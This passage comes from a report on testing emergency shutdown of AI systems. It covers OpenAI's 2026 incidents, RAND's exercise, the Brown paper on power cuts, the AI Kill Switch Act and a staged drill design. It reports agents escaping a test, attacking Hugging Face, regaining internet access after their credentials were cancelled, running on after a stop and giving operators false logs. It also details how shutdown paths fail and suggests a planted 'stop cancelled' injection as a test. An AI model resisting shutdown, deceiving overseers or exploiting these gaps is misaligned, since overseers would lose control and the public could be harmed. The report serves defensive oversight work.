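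Control Room's 35 seconds therefore measure only the time until the job can no longer get output from a model, not the full time to stop. A test that monitors the engines will pass even if a program the agent launched is still running elsewhere. Testers could catch this by having a canary agent start a harmless program and checking whether that program is still running after the stop.

A copy of a model on someone else's computers would run without Control Room's permission, so no test of Control Room could cover it. OpenAI can reduce this risk by protecting the files that contain its models, and after the July incident it moved the affected ones to restricted storage.

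### The training pauses

OpenAI also stopped much larger parts of its research twice. Immediately after the July incident, it paused every research-cluster run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. In September, after the run that failed to stop automatically, OpenAI again paused some training, evaluation and other tool use by its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider.

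These pauses showed that a leading AI company can decide to halt valuable work and keep it halted for days or weeks. Facebook's storm drills had given its managers practice in accepting disruptions they had planned, but OpenAI's managers accepted the pauses without knowing when they would end, at what the company called "great cost".

The pauses were poor tests of an emergency stop, however. OpenAI has not published how long they took to take effect. It also chose what to halt and when, which it could not do if a government ordered the shutdown, a prospect raised by proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued through the August pause. Because every halt was partial, the pauses did not show what would happen to customers, or to OpenAI's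 internal tools, if every model stopped.

Restarting was slower than stopping, as it was for Google Cloud's servers in Iowa. OpenAI restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of job before letting it resume. Four weeks after the incident, a significant number of jobs involving its unreleased Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure systems. A company that expects a long restart has a reason to hesitate before stopping, so rehearsing the restart may also speed up the decision to stop.

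OpenAI used the August pause to strengthen its isolation and extend its monitoring. In September the monitoring caught the model that reached the chatbot, but the stop that should have followed did not work. A live test of the automatic stop could easily have been among the conditions for resuming training, as the NRC required for the trip breakers before letting Salem restart.

Control Room makes a wider test possible. The published descriptions explain how to stop one job by its ID, but switching off the whole service should halt every research job under its control, because the engines refuse all requests when it is down. OpenAI could switch it off for a planned hour, with canary workloads on each kind of engine, and see what kept running. The lost hour of research would be small compared with the two-week pause.

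## Government-ordered AI shutdown: an exercise, a real order and proposed laws

When OpenAI paused parts of its research in 2026, it stopped its own jobs on its own computers, at times it chose. A government trying to stop an AI system would have to give orders to the companies that own the model, the data centre and the power supply, and its officials might never have seen the equipment. The United States has had little practice at this. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, had officials and analysts talk through such a crisis. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew them. Members of Congress have since proposed a general power to order shutdowns.

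### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of a tabletop exercise that RAND carried out over two months from spring 2025. Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 players, who did not have to prepare. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security advisor.

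In the first half, the players learned of a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack by themselves. The agents had spread worldwide and begun taking control of factories. Their motives were unknown, and they did not communicate.

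The players' first difficulty was that they could not choose a response without knowing who the attacker was. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war that called for military moves to deter China elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before the agent spread further. They thought it would be very hard to do both.

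They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. OpenAI's later rule, to pause a model unless staff can show that the alarm is false, likewise doesn't require anyone to identify the cause before acting. Such steps are also easier to rehearse, since the drill doesn't depend on a finding that may take weeks.

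The second difficulty was the shutdown itself. Players in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected, but they did not know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could carry out a shutdown on that scale. When they tried to list the infrastructure to unplug first, they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. Because it lists industries rather than individual facilities, an official could not use it to find out which pumping station to call.

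Many of the robots might have come from foreign manufacturers, whose help the government would also need. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, because a compromised machine might not obey a remote command. A switch that can turn off every delivery robot in a city would also be useful to an attacker, and in two of the runs players raised concerns about security and civil rights if such switches became common.

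The exercise tested only the decision link of the stop path, and it showed that players lacked much of what they needed to decide. In the second half, players learned from the script that AI agents were responsible, whereas OpenAI's staff took weeks to understand what their own alerts meant. The players' job ended with a recommendation to the president, so nobody had to find out who could switch off a particular factory. The week between the two halves was scripted, so the exercise produced no estimate of the time to stop.

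The players' doubts about a wide shutdown are therefore informed opinions about a capability that nobody tried out. They are worth taking seriously because every group raised them, but the scenario encouraged them by having the government consider shutting down digital systems and having the players discuss options prepared by fictional staff. The groups also differed in makeup. By RAND's count, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The third run had one official and 11 analysts.

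Testing small parts of a shutdown for real could settle some of the doubts. An agency could pick one city and give its staff a day to list the companies whose robots operate there, with the name and phone number of someone at each company who can stop them. Then it could call the numbers at night. This would cost little more than the tabletop exercise and would show whether the list exists, which the players could only guess.

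Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. A shutdown is most useful before that point, when officials have the least evidence that it is necessary. Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted a detailed response plan ready before such a crisis. The plan would need to specify how much evidence justifies a shutdown, and a tabletop exercise is a good way to find out whether officials agree on that.

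### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order had a narrower purpose. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, said the models' cybersecurity abilities were so advanced that the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*.

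Export controls limit who may receive a technology. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A company that offers a model over the internet usually knows its customers' account and payment details but not every user's citizenship, so it can't easily block only users of certain citizenships. Withdrawing the model from everyone is the safest way to comply.

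The order did exercise part of a stop path. Officials decided to act and sent the order to one easily identified company, which obeyed. The result was also easy to confirm, because customers who tried to use the model would find it gone.

The order did not test whether anyone could stop a system that was out of control. According to the sponsors, the government was concerned about what people might do with the models, and nothing in their account suggests that either model was resisting its operators or had copied itself elsewhere. Ending customers' access also doesn't stop a company from running a model internally, as OpenAI was doing with an unreleased model when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The order was most like a product recall in which the manufacturer cooperates and the product stays where it is.

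A recall can still provide evidence about the later steps of a shutdown. If the company and the department logged when the order arrived, when the last customer lost access and what broke for customers in between, they could measure how long a cooperative company takes to carry out a government order. An emergency stop of the same service is unlikely to be faster unless the company had prepared for it, and an uncooperative system would probably make it slower.

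### Cutting the electricity

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly if a model kept running and its developer couldn't or wouldn't stop it. They treat a power cut as the last of six responses, each tried only after the earlier ones had failed.

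| Response | Who carries it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
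| 4. Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the site's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

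The first three responses went wrong in OpenAI's July incident: monitoring missed the attack on Hugging Face, agents got back online after responders had cancelled their credentials, and one version of the model kept running after the shutdown. The fourth was not needed because OpenAI ran the jobs itself and was willing to stop them.

If each of the six successive responses failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all six would fail together once in a million emergencies. But Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable AI system would try to cause several of these failures at once, for example by feeding its operators false monitoring data, deceiving the people who could order a shutdown, or compromising the computers that would carry it out. If one in ten failures of the first response came from a cause that also defeated the other five, all six would fail in about 1% of emergencies,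 ten thousand times as often. The same arithmetic applies to Salem's two trip breakers, except that here the common cause may be the AI system that people are trying to shut down.

The paper sets aside the most extreme emergencies, in which officials might ignore legal obstacles, and considers a moderately dangerous agent running on identifiable hardware. In its example, a mid-sized company licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for cybersecurity work and runs it on rented space in a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extorting money. It gives the company false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or the computers it runs on.

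Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the agent, backup power, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would apply it.

Finding the agent is harder than finding the computers that trained it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, which means many more sites could host it, and those sites are smaller and less conspicuous. Testers could measure the difficulty by having a cooperating company run a harmless agent on rented computers, giving investigators only the traces it leaves on the internet, and timing how long they take to reach the right building.

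Cutting grid power may not shut down a data centre, because operators work hard to make sure that backup power takes over. The paper cites two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. *Flexing their intelligence* (2026), from the trade magazine pv magazine, describes a similar event in Ashburn, Virginia, which has the densest concentration of data centres in the world. In July 2026 a fault on a transmission line led data centres there to switch to backup supplies, and more than 3 gigawatts of demand, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, left the grid almost instantly.

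Operators test their generators to make sure this transfer works, and every successful test is also evidence that cutting the grid supply would not stop the computers. Google's London data centre lost power in October 2026 only because its generators failed as well. To stop an agent by cutting power, someone would have to disable the generators and batteries as well as the grid connection. That takes either access to the site or the operator's cooperation, and an operator who cooperated could stop the agent without a power cut.

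Waiting for the fuel to run out is a poor alternative. If a site has enough for 48 hours, an agent could use that time to copy itself, and the site's operator could order more fuel. The paper adds that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

A government trying to cut power to an AI system would face a legal obstacle before a physical one. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a* (2026) explains that the rules for the American grid were not written for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually obtain a court order, but by then the AI agent might have moved elsewhere.

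Federal emergency powers over electricity can reach data centres, but to prevent blackouts rather than to shut down AI. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports an October 2026 order that lets a power distributor tell customers with very large demand to switch to backup supplies. This frees electricity for other customers while the data centre's computers keep running. Officials who had used the order successfully might reasonably think they had practised disconnecting a data centre, but they would have practised the switch to backup power that could keep it running if the government cut its grid supply to shut it down.

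A full test of a power cut would require cutting both the grid supply and the backup at one site. Meta's drills show that a company can do this safely to its own data centres after months of preparation. A government could not easily do it to a commercial site that rents space to hundreds of customers, most of whom would have nothing to do with the agent.

Much of the rest can be rehearsed without cutting any power. Lawyers could draft the application in advance, identify the court, and time how long they take to find the utility that serves a given address. The utility's engineers could say whether they can disconnect that address alone. Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown when companies won't act, so whether a shutdown works may well depend on how long this paperwork takes.

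### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Colgan and colleagues argue that most proposals for stopping AI systems focus on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Who should decide is also unsettled. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. Until lawmakers answer those questions, a drill of a government order has to assume the answers.

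Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Developers would keep control of the switch, and Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the department would get no direct access to their servers.

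The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has something to say about each link of the stop path.

| Link | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Detect | The company reports an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it |
| Decide | The Secretary, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, determines that an incident has occurred |
| Deliver | The Secretary orders the company to act in proportion to the incident; the company notifies users where practicable |
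| Halt | The company must be able to stop the model producing output, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down |
| Confirm | The company tells the Secretary that it has carried out the order, and the department verifies this by audit, data from the system, inspection or other forensic review |

The verification in the last row is stronger than OpenAI's own check in July, which missed a running model. But the department verifies a shutdown only after an order. The bill does not require a company to test its shutdown capability beforehand, or the department to rehearse giving an order. A company could therefore appear to comply for years with a switch that had stopped working, and first test it in an emergency. American stock exchanges must test their trading halts with designated firms.

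The bill also does not define shutdown or set a time limit in hours or minutes, and a test needs both to have a pass mark. A company that had only cut off the model's output, as Control Room does, could claim to have obeyed. The bill requires the department to publish shutdown standards within 180 days, which could fill the gap, but those standards would be voluntary.

The department might also be able to require testing through the binding rules, which it must write within 90 days and revisit every year. The rules must require companies to "maintain" the capability, and a regulator could reasonably decide that maintaining a switch includes testing it. Companies might answer that Congress would have mentioned testing if it had meant to require it. Congress could settle the argument by adding a sentence to the bill that requires a yearly demonstration in front of an inspector.

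Under a clause on penalties, a technical defect that puts a company in breach does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This encourages testing, because a company that finds a broken switch can repair it without fear of a fine. However, if a company never looks for defects, the 30 days never begin. The clause might even protect a company whose switch first fails when the government orders it to be used, provided that the company repairs it within a month. Limiting the protection to defects that a company finds in its own tests, or reports before an order, would still encourage testing without protecting companies that first discover a defect during an order.

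The bill would also exempt the information companies submit from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy is sensible because a list of faults in shutdown systems would help an attacker. But the exemption would also prevent outside researchers from learning how often the switches fail. That figure is needed for the formula λτ/2, and no single company can estimate it alone. The department could publish totals across all companies without naming any of them.

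### Incidents that begin in a test

The bill lets the Secretary act only after a "covered incident". The term includes sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from monitoring, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and loss of control, which the bill defines as the pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. These count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses.

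The exclusion is sensible. Without it, companies would have to report an incident each time a model failed to stop when told to in a laboratory test such as ShutdownMod, which would give them a reason to avoid such tests.

But the incident that the sponsors cited in support of their bill also began in a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes. The article adds that OpenAI had not released the model involved, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. One could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the test continued.

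The difference could have mattered. An OpenAI team noticed the activity around 26 May. If the bill had been law, had covered that activity and had treated the team's knowledge as the company's, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Excluding only events that stay inside the test environment would protect honest testing and still cover escapes.

The bill's thresholds leave another gap. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The mid-sized company in the Brown paper's example would probably earn too little to be covered. The developer that licensed the model to it might be covered but could not stop the agent. The Secretary could change the definitions by rule, and a tabletop exercise based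 on the Brown example would be a quick way to decide whether that is necessary.

A company covered by the bill could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. That is severe for a company near the threshold for coverage, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would lose more by shutting it down than by paying the maximum fine. The department could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, where, according to the Brown paper, a dispute with an unwilling company would probably end up anyway. The order would stay in force during an appeal.

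### The state of the legislation

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the U.S. House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If Congress does not, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu will be part of the leadership of a Democratic House in the next Congress, and he is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Either bill could include a requirement to test shutdowns.

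California's legislature passed a bill with a similar duty, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Before training a large model, developers would have had to be able to shut it down promptly and to write down the conditions under which they would do so. The bill would also have required a yearly audit by an outside firm. It did not explicitly require a trial shutdown, but an auditor asked to confirm that a company could shut a model down "promptly" would have had good grounds to ask for one. H.R. 9917 does not require regular audits, so nobody would be asked to confirm this until after an emergency order.

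Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas that include third-party audits and incident reporting. A state could not then send an auditor to watch a shutdown test, even if federal law required no test. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline of a revised bill that would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Its text had not appeared a week later.

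## What the cases share and what a credible test of AI shutdown would involve

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a shutdown capability but does not describe a test for it. The failures at reactors, trading firms, cloud companies and AI laboratories suggest what such a test should include. The table shows which part of the stop path each case involved.

| Case | Link that failed or that people tested | Had earlier tests exercised it? | Test that would expose the fault or gap |
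|---|---|---|---|
| Salem, 1983 | Halt: the undervoltage releases stuck | Yes, but the fault came and went | Measuring force and speed and comparing the results over time |
| Buncefield, 2005 | Detect: the tank's high-level switch did not act | Yes, and it passed | Inspecting the switch in the state in which testers left it |
| Macondo, 2010 | Halt: faulty control pods, and blades that could not cut a bent pipe | Not regularly, and never on a bent pipe | Battery and wiring checks; for the blades, a trial on land |
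| Knight Capital, 2012 | Decide: no guidance on when to disconnect | No | A tabletop exercise |
| CME, March 2020 | Deliver: staff stopped trading by hand, a minute late | No, rehearsals used electronic messages | Timing the manual stop |
| Facebook, 2021 | Deliver: engineers could not reach the routers to repair them | No, the network stayed up in every drill | Reaching a router without the usual network and login |
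| Google Cloud, 2025 | Deliver: the switch took 40 minutes to reach every region | Google has not said | A timed trial, then a restart under load |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Halt: the switch stopped a rule but broke customers' websites | Yes, on other kinds of rule | Using the switch on every kind of rule, then loading a page |
| RAND's exercise, 2025 | Decide, in discussion only | Not applicable | Phoning the companies that would have to act |
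| ShutdownMod, 2026 | Halt: whether a model chooses to stop | Not applicable | A drill that starts before anyone has sent an order |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Decide: staff let the run continue | OpenAI has not published a drill | A tabletop exercise about a hacking test that attacks the wrong target |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Halt, then decide: the automatic stop failed and confused staff | OpenAI has not published a drill | Stopping a harmless run, then a drill with the automatic stop disabled |

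Staff at Buncefield, Salem and Cloudflare had tested the part that later failed, and it had passed, so repeating the same tests more often would have helped little. In most of the other failures, no earlier test had covered the part that failed, or the company has not disclosed one, and several of those parts depended on people. Technicians can test a breaker by themselves, but testing how managers make a decision takes up the managers' time and may reveal that they disagree.

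### How the cases differ

Salem's operators could stop their reactor from one control room, but stopping an AI agent may take a developer, a cloud company and a customer whose staff have never spoken to each other. A drill would then need the consent of all three. American stock exchanges dealt with this problem by requiring designated trading firms to join a rehearsal every year, and an AI developer could write a similar duty into its contracts.

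The cases also differ in whether the thing to be stopped reacts. A seized valve does not, whereas OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day of the company resuming its evaluations. Testers therefore need at least one canary workload that resists being stopped. It can be a short program, not necessarily an AI model, that responds to a lost connection by trying a second password, then a second network route, then copying itself to another test machine. The program stays harmless if it can reach only the testers' own machines, and it does the same thing in every run, so the testers can compare results. It tries only the methods its programmers thought of, so a security team should also try to defeat the shutdown mechanism from time to time.

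The more disruptive a test is, the less often it can run. Pressing the test button on a household RCD takes a few seconds, while stopping an AI service may leave a hospital without a tool its staff use all day. It makes sense to run tests that disrupt little weekly and more disruptive ones yearly, as long as the yearly tests exercise something the weekly ones cannot.

### What the test has to stop

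Suppose a developer's agents run in clusters (groups of linked computers) that the developer owns, on machines it rents from two cloud companies, and on its customers' computers. The agents on customers' computers send their requests to a model that the developer hosts.

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and determines which actions it can take. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* uses this distinction to explain why telling an agent to stop does little if it can keep using its tools. The developer can stop sending model output to every agent at once, much as OpenAI's Control Room does for research jobs, but a harness on a customer's computer can still carry out steps it has already received.

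The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should be able to halt agents immediately, if necessary by restricting their network access and their communication with the model. An opinion article in Gulf News stresses the NCSC's point that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough.

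Other parts of the advice make a drill easier to run. The NCSC recommends that each agent have its own identity, short-lived credentials such as passwords and keys, and named people responsible for it. If 50 agents share one password, cancelling it cuts off all 50, and testers can't tell from the records which of them carried on. The advice also counts open login sessions as part of an agent's blast radius, because on many systems a session continues after someone cancels the password that started it.

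Some precautions can make it harder to deliver a stop order. DIGIT describes the NCSC's four-level scale of network restrictions, which runs from unrestricted access to no external access with a model on local machines. An agent at the most restricted level can do the least damage elsewhere, but a remote stop order can't reach it, so someone may have to go to the machine. A developer should therefore place a canary at every level it uses.

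In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire proposed that organisations run a "stand-down drill" before giving agents access to their systems. Testers tell an agent to stop, then check that it can no longer reach any system and has stopped acting. They must do this while agents are working as a team. The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents cooperated when they were supposed to work separately, supports that requirement. Organisations would also need to repeat the drill after deployment, because later changes to the agents or the computers they run on can stop the shutdown from working.

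Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, gives a more detailed procedure for companies that run broadband networks. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a supplier, then withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer worked, the agent's delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. The next table adapts this test to the imagined developer, whose agents must all halt within 15 minutes of a stop order sent at noon.

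| What could outlast the stop | What the canary agents do beforehand | Evidence that it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A queued action | Schedule an email to a test supplier for 12:30 | The supplier's mailbox stays empty |
| A credential | Log in to a test account and leave the session open | The password and the open session both fail when testers try them |
| A delegated task | Give half the job to an agent on the other cloud | The second agent makes no changes after 12:15 |
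| A program the agent started | Launch a program that writes the time to a file every second | The last time in the file is before 12:15 |
| An automatic restart | Run under an orchestrator that replaces lost copies | No new copy starts work for 24 hours |

None of the evidence in the last column should come from the system that sent the order. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system that acknowledges an order to stop while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. The operator would see the confirmation and have no reason to look further.

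Testers can also mistake a program's silence for a successful stop. If the stop cuts the network, a program that reports to a distant server will go quiet even if it is still running. The program in the table therefore writes to a file on its own machine, which testers read there afterwards.

For larger tests, the cloud companies' usage records and the electricity meters at the developer's clusters provide evidence that agents can't easily alter. The meters are too coarse to reveal one small job that is still running.

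### Five stages

Each stage tests something the previous ones could not. The 15- and 30-minute limits are illustrative. A developer should base its own limits on how much damage its agents could do in that time.

| Stage | The developer passes if | Organisers abort if | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Everyone names the same people to order a stop and approve a restart, and every phone number works | A real incident needs the participants | A facilitator from outside the teams |
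| Canary workloads | Every canary halts within 15 minutes and stays halted for 24 hours, while a control group keeps working | Real work slows or stops | An engineer who did not build the stop |
| One cluster | Every agent there halts within 15 minutes, its work does not move elsewhere, and no action happens twice after the restart | Errors for customers exceed a limit agreed beforehand | Internal auditors and an affected customer |
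| Unannounced stop with staff missing | The remaining staff order the stop within 30 minutes of the alert, and the cluster then passes as before | A real alert arrives, or a responder is about to do something irreversible | A proctor beside each responder |
| All sites together | Every site halts on time, according to records the developer does not control, and service returns safely | A customer's substitute for the service fails | An outside evaluator and engineers from both cloud companies |

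The abort rules protect customers and staff, and organisers should not use them to call off a test because the stop isn't working. If agents carry on after the order to stop, the organisers should treat it as a real emergency and use a wider stop, such as disconnecting the whole cluster. An aborted test counts as a failure until the developer has repeated it. Google applied the same rule to services that sat out its drills.

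In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator presents an alert like the one OpenAI's staff dismissed on 27 June, in which a scan seems to come from an approved hacking evaluation. Participants decide whether to stop the run, then list who can halt the agents at each site. The NCSC had already advised organisations in May 2026 to include misuse and loss of control of agents in their incident plans, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

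Participants then phone everyone on the list. They can also try an exercise from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. They pick a random service account (one that software uses to log in) and time how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach. If that takes a day, it will be too slow in an emergency.

**Canary workloads.** About 20 canary agents run at each site, in teams arranged as in the earlier table. The program that resists runs alongside them. Testers send the real stop order by its real route. Tsipursky also suggests putting a malicious instruction in a document that the agent has to summarise. In a shutdown test, the planted text could claim that the stop has been cancelled. This stage takes few enough resources to run every week and after every change to the stop, the orchestrator or the login system.

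The developer now stops real agents, starting with its smallest cluster, on a date it has announced. Engineers disable failover for the test and prove afterwards that it works again.

This is also the first test of returning to service. According to Gulf News, staff may need to check unfinished transactions, correct records and find out whether scheduled work is still active before they restart anything. Suppose an agent sent a payment but was stopped before recording it. It might pay again when restarted, so staff should compare its records with the bank's before it resumes.

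Queued work needs a similar review, since an instruction that was sensible before the stop may be wrong by the time the system restarts. Credentials cancelled by the stop should still fail after the restart, but restoring a system from a backup can revive them. The agents should restart a few at a time so that they don't overload their shared databases, as Google's servers did in Iowa.

One test would be an unannounced stop with staff missing. The organisers tell customers that a test will take place within three months, but not the date. On a Saturday night, they have a canary agent scan some test machines and trigger an alert. This would show whether anyone is paged within an hour on a Saturday, a question SANS asks. The two managers who normally approve a stop have agreed not to answer their phones. The usual chat and login tools are unavailable, and the automatic stop is off, so the people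 on duty have to notice that it hasn't acted.

The drill itself creates risks. Because the automatic stop is off during the drill, a proctor needs a working way to trigger it if a real emergency begins, and engineers must switch it back on and test it afterwards. The proctors carry a list of the drill's alerts and end the drill immediately if staff report one that isn't on it. A frightened responder might wipe a disk or notify the police, so each responder has a proctor close by.

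A test that stops one cluster leaves the developer's other systems running, as Facebook's storm drills did before 2021. Only a test that stops every site shows what responders can do without those systems, including the developer's own AI agents. If engineers rely on the agents to read logs or write commands, they lose that help as soon as the stop works.

The developer stops its clusters, both cloud companies cut off the machines it rents, and customers who have agreed to take part halt the harnesses on their computers. A two-hour shutdown should be long enough to catch restarts by a tool that reapplies settings every hour. The weekly canaries cover anything that restarts overnight.

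Eurasia Review argues that defence organisations should show that they can continue essential work without the AI, and customers in this stage should do the same. The abort rule has to allow for restart time. If the previous stages showed that restoring service takes 50 minutes, a customer who can't manage without it for that long should not be part of the test.

After each stage, the developer should fix the faults and repeat whatever failed. SANS also asks how long a team would need to turn a weekend's worth of evidence into a single timeline it would be willing to defend. Writing such a timeline after the drill would show whether the logs are good enough to reconstruct a real incident.

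An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of how fast a prepared organisation can act. Eurasia Review reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. After detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute controlled both the runs and the machines, but the imagined developer would also have to coordinate with two cloud companies and its customers.

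### What laboratories have disclosed

Outsiders can't tell how close any AI laboratory is to passing such a test. Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for advanced AI, compared what five companies had published about containing a model that tries to escape human control. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian account of a TechCrunch report, says Guidelight found few protocols ready for an emergency.

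Guidelight judged OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI on six practices, including monitoring systems used inside the company, suspending work after a rise in flagged behaviour, and publishing the results of independent checks. OpenAI scored highest, at 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. OpenAI earned its score largely by pausing work after safety incidents and describing what had to happen before it resumed, but Guidelight found no formal public plan for future incidents.

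Guidelight used only public material, so a low score may just mean that a company keeps its plans private. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it has a process for restricting a model or taking it offline, and that it has used this process. That is better evidence than an untested plan, but it doesn't show how long the process takes or whether it reaches every copy of the model.

Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies should settle in advance who has the authority to take a model offline and what would justify doing so. Outsiders would learn more from the published results of a staged test than from a published plan. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked experts to recommend emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work, according to Gulf News.

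### Objections to full-scale drills

A developer that earns $10 billion a year takes in about $1.1 million an hour, so stopping everything for two hours once a year to test a shutdown would cost it at most about $2.3 million in revenue, or 0.02% of the total, plus staff time. The developer might also break its contracts. If it has promised customers 99.9% availability, it is allowed only about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so its contracts would have to exclude announced tests. Customers would also bear costs.

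Most of the tests in the first table would have required shutting down little or nothing, and the ones for Knight Capital and for OpenAI in July needed only a conversation. This is a good reason to spend most of the effort on the early stages. The last stage is still necessary, because only a stop at every site can expose a dependency that all the sites share.

Drills can cause outages, as Google's did, and a rehearsal at Knight Capital led to a trading loss. Enlarging the test in stages reduces the danger, because a fault in the restart should appear first in the smallest cluster. If a drill does cause an outage, engineers are already at their desks with a plan for reversing it.

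The objection remains strong for customers such as hospitals, where an error could injure someone. A developer should leave these customers out of shutdown tests until they have a working substitute for its service, and should record their sites as untested.

Drills could teach an AI system how its shutdown works. An agent that observes a drill might learn which network connection carries the shutdown order, or how long it has before its credentials expire. The concern is reasonable, since the NCSC warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the technical controls around them. Agents that keep notes, or share a message board as OpenAI's did, could pass on what they learned. Later models could also learn it if a company trained them on the drill logs.

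Developers can reduce this risk by storing drill records where agents can't read them, keeping those records out of training data, and using simple programs instead of AI models when a test only checks whether the shutdown order is delivered. But secrecy is weak protection, because agents may read the company's code and documents during ordinary work. Cryptographers design ciphers on the assumption that an opponent knows how they work, and a shutdown should meet the same standard. Having the inference engine refuse to produce a model's output meets it fairly well, because an agent that knows about the refusal still can't make the engine respond. Developers should replace any stop that works only if agents don't know about it, and it is safer to discover this weakness in a drill than in an emergency.

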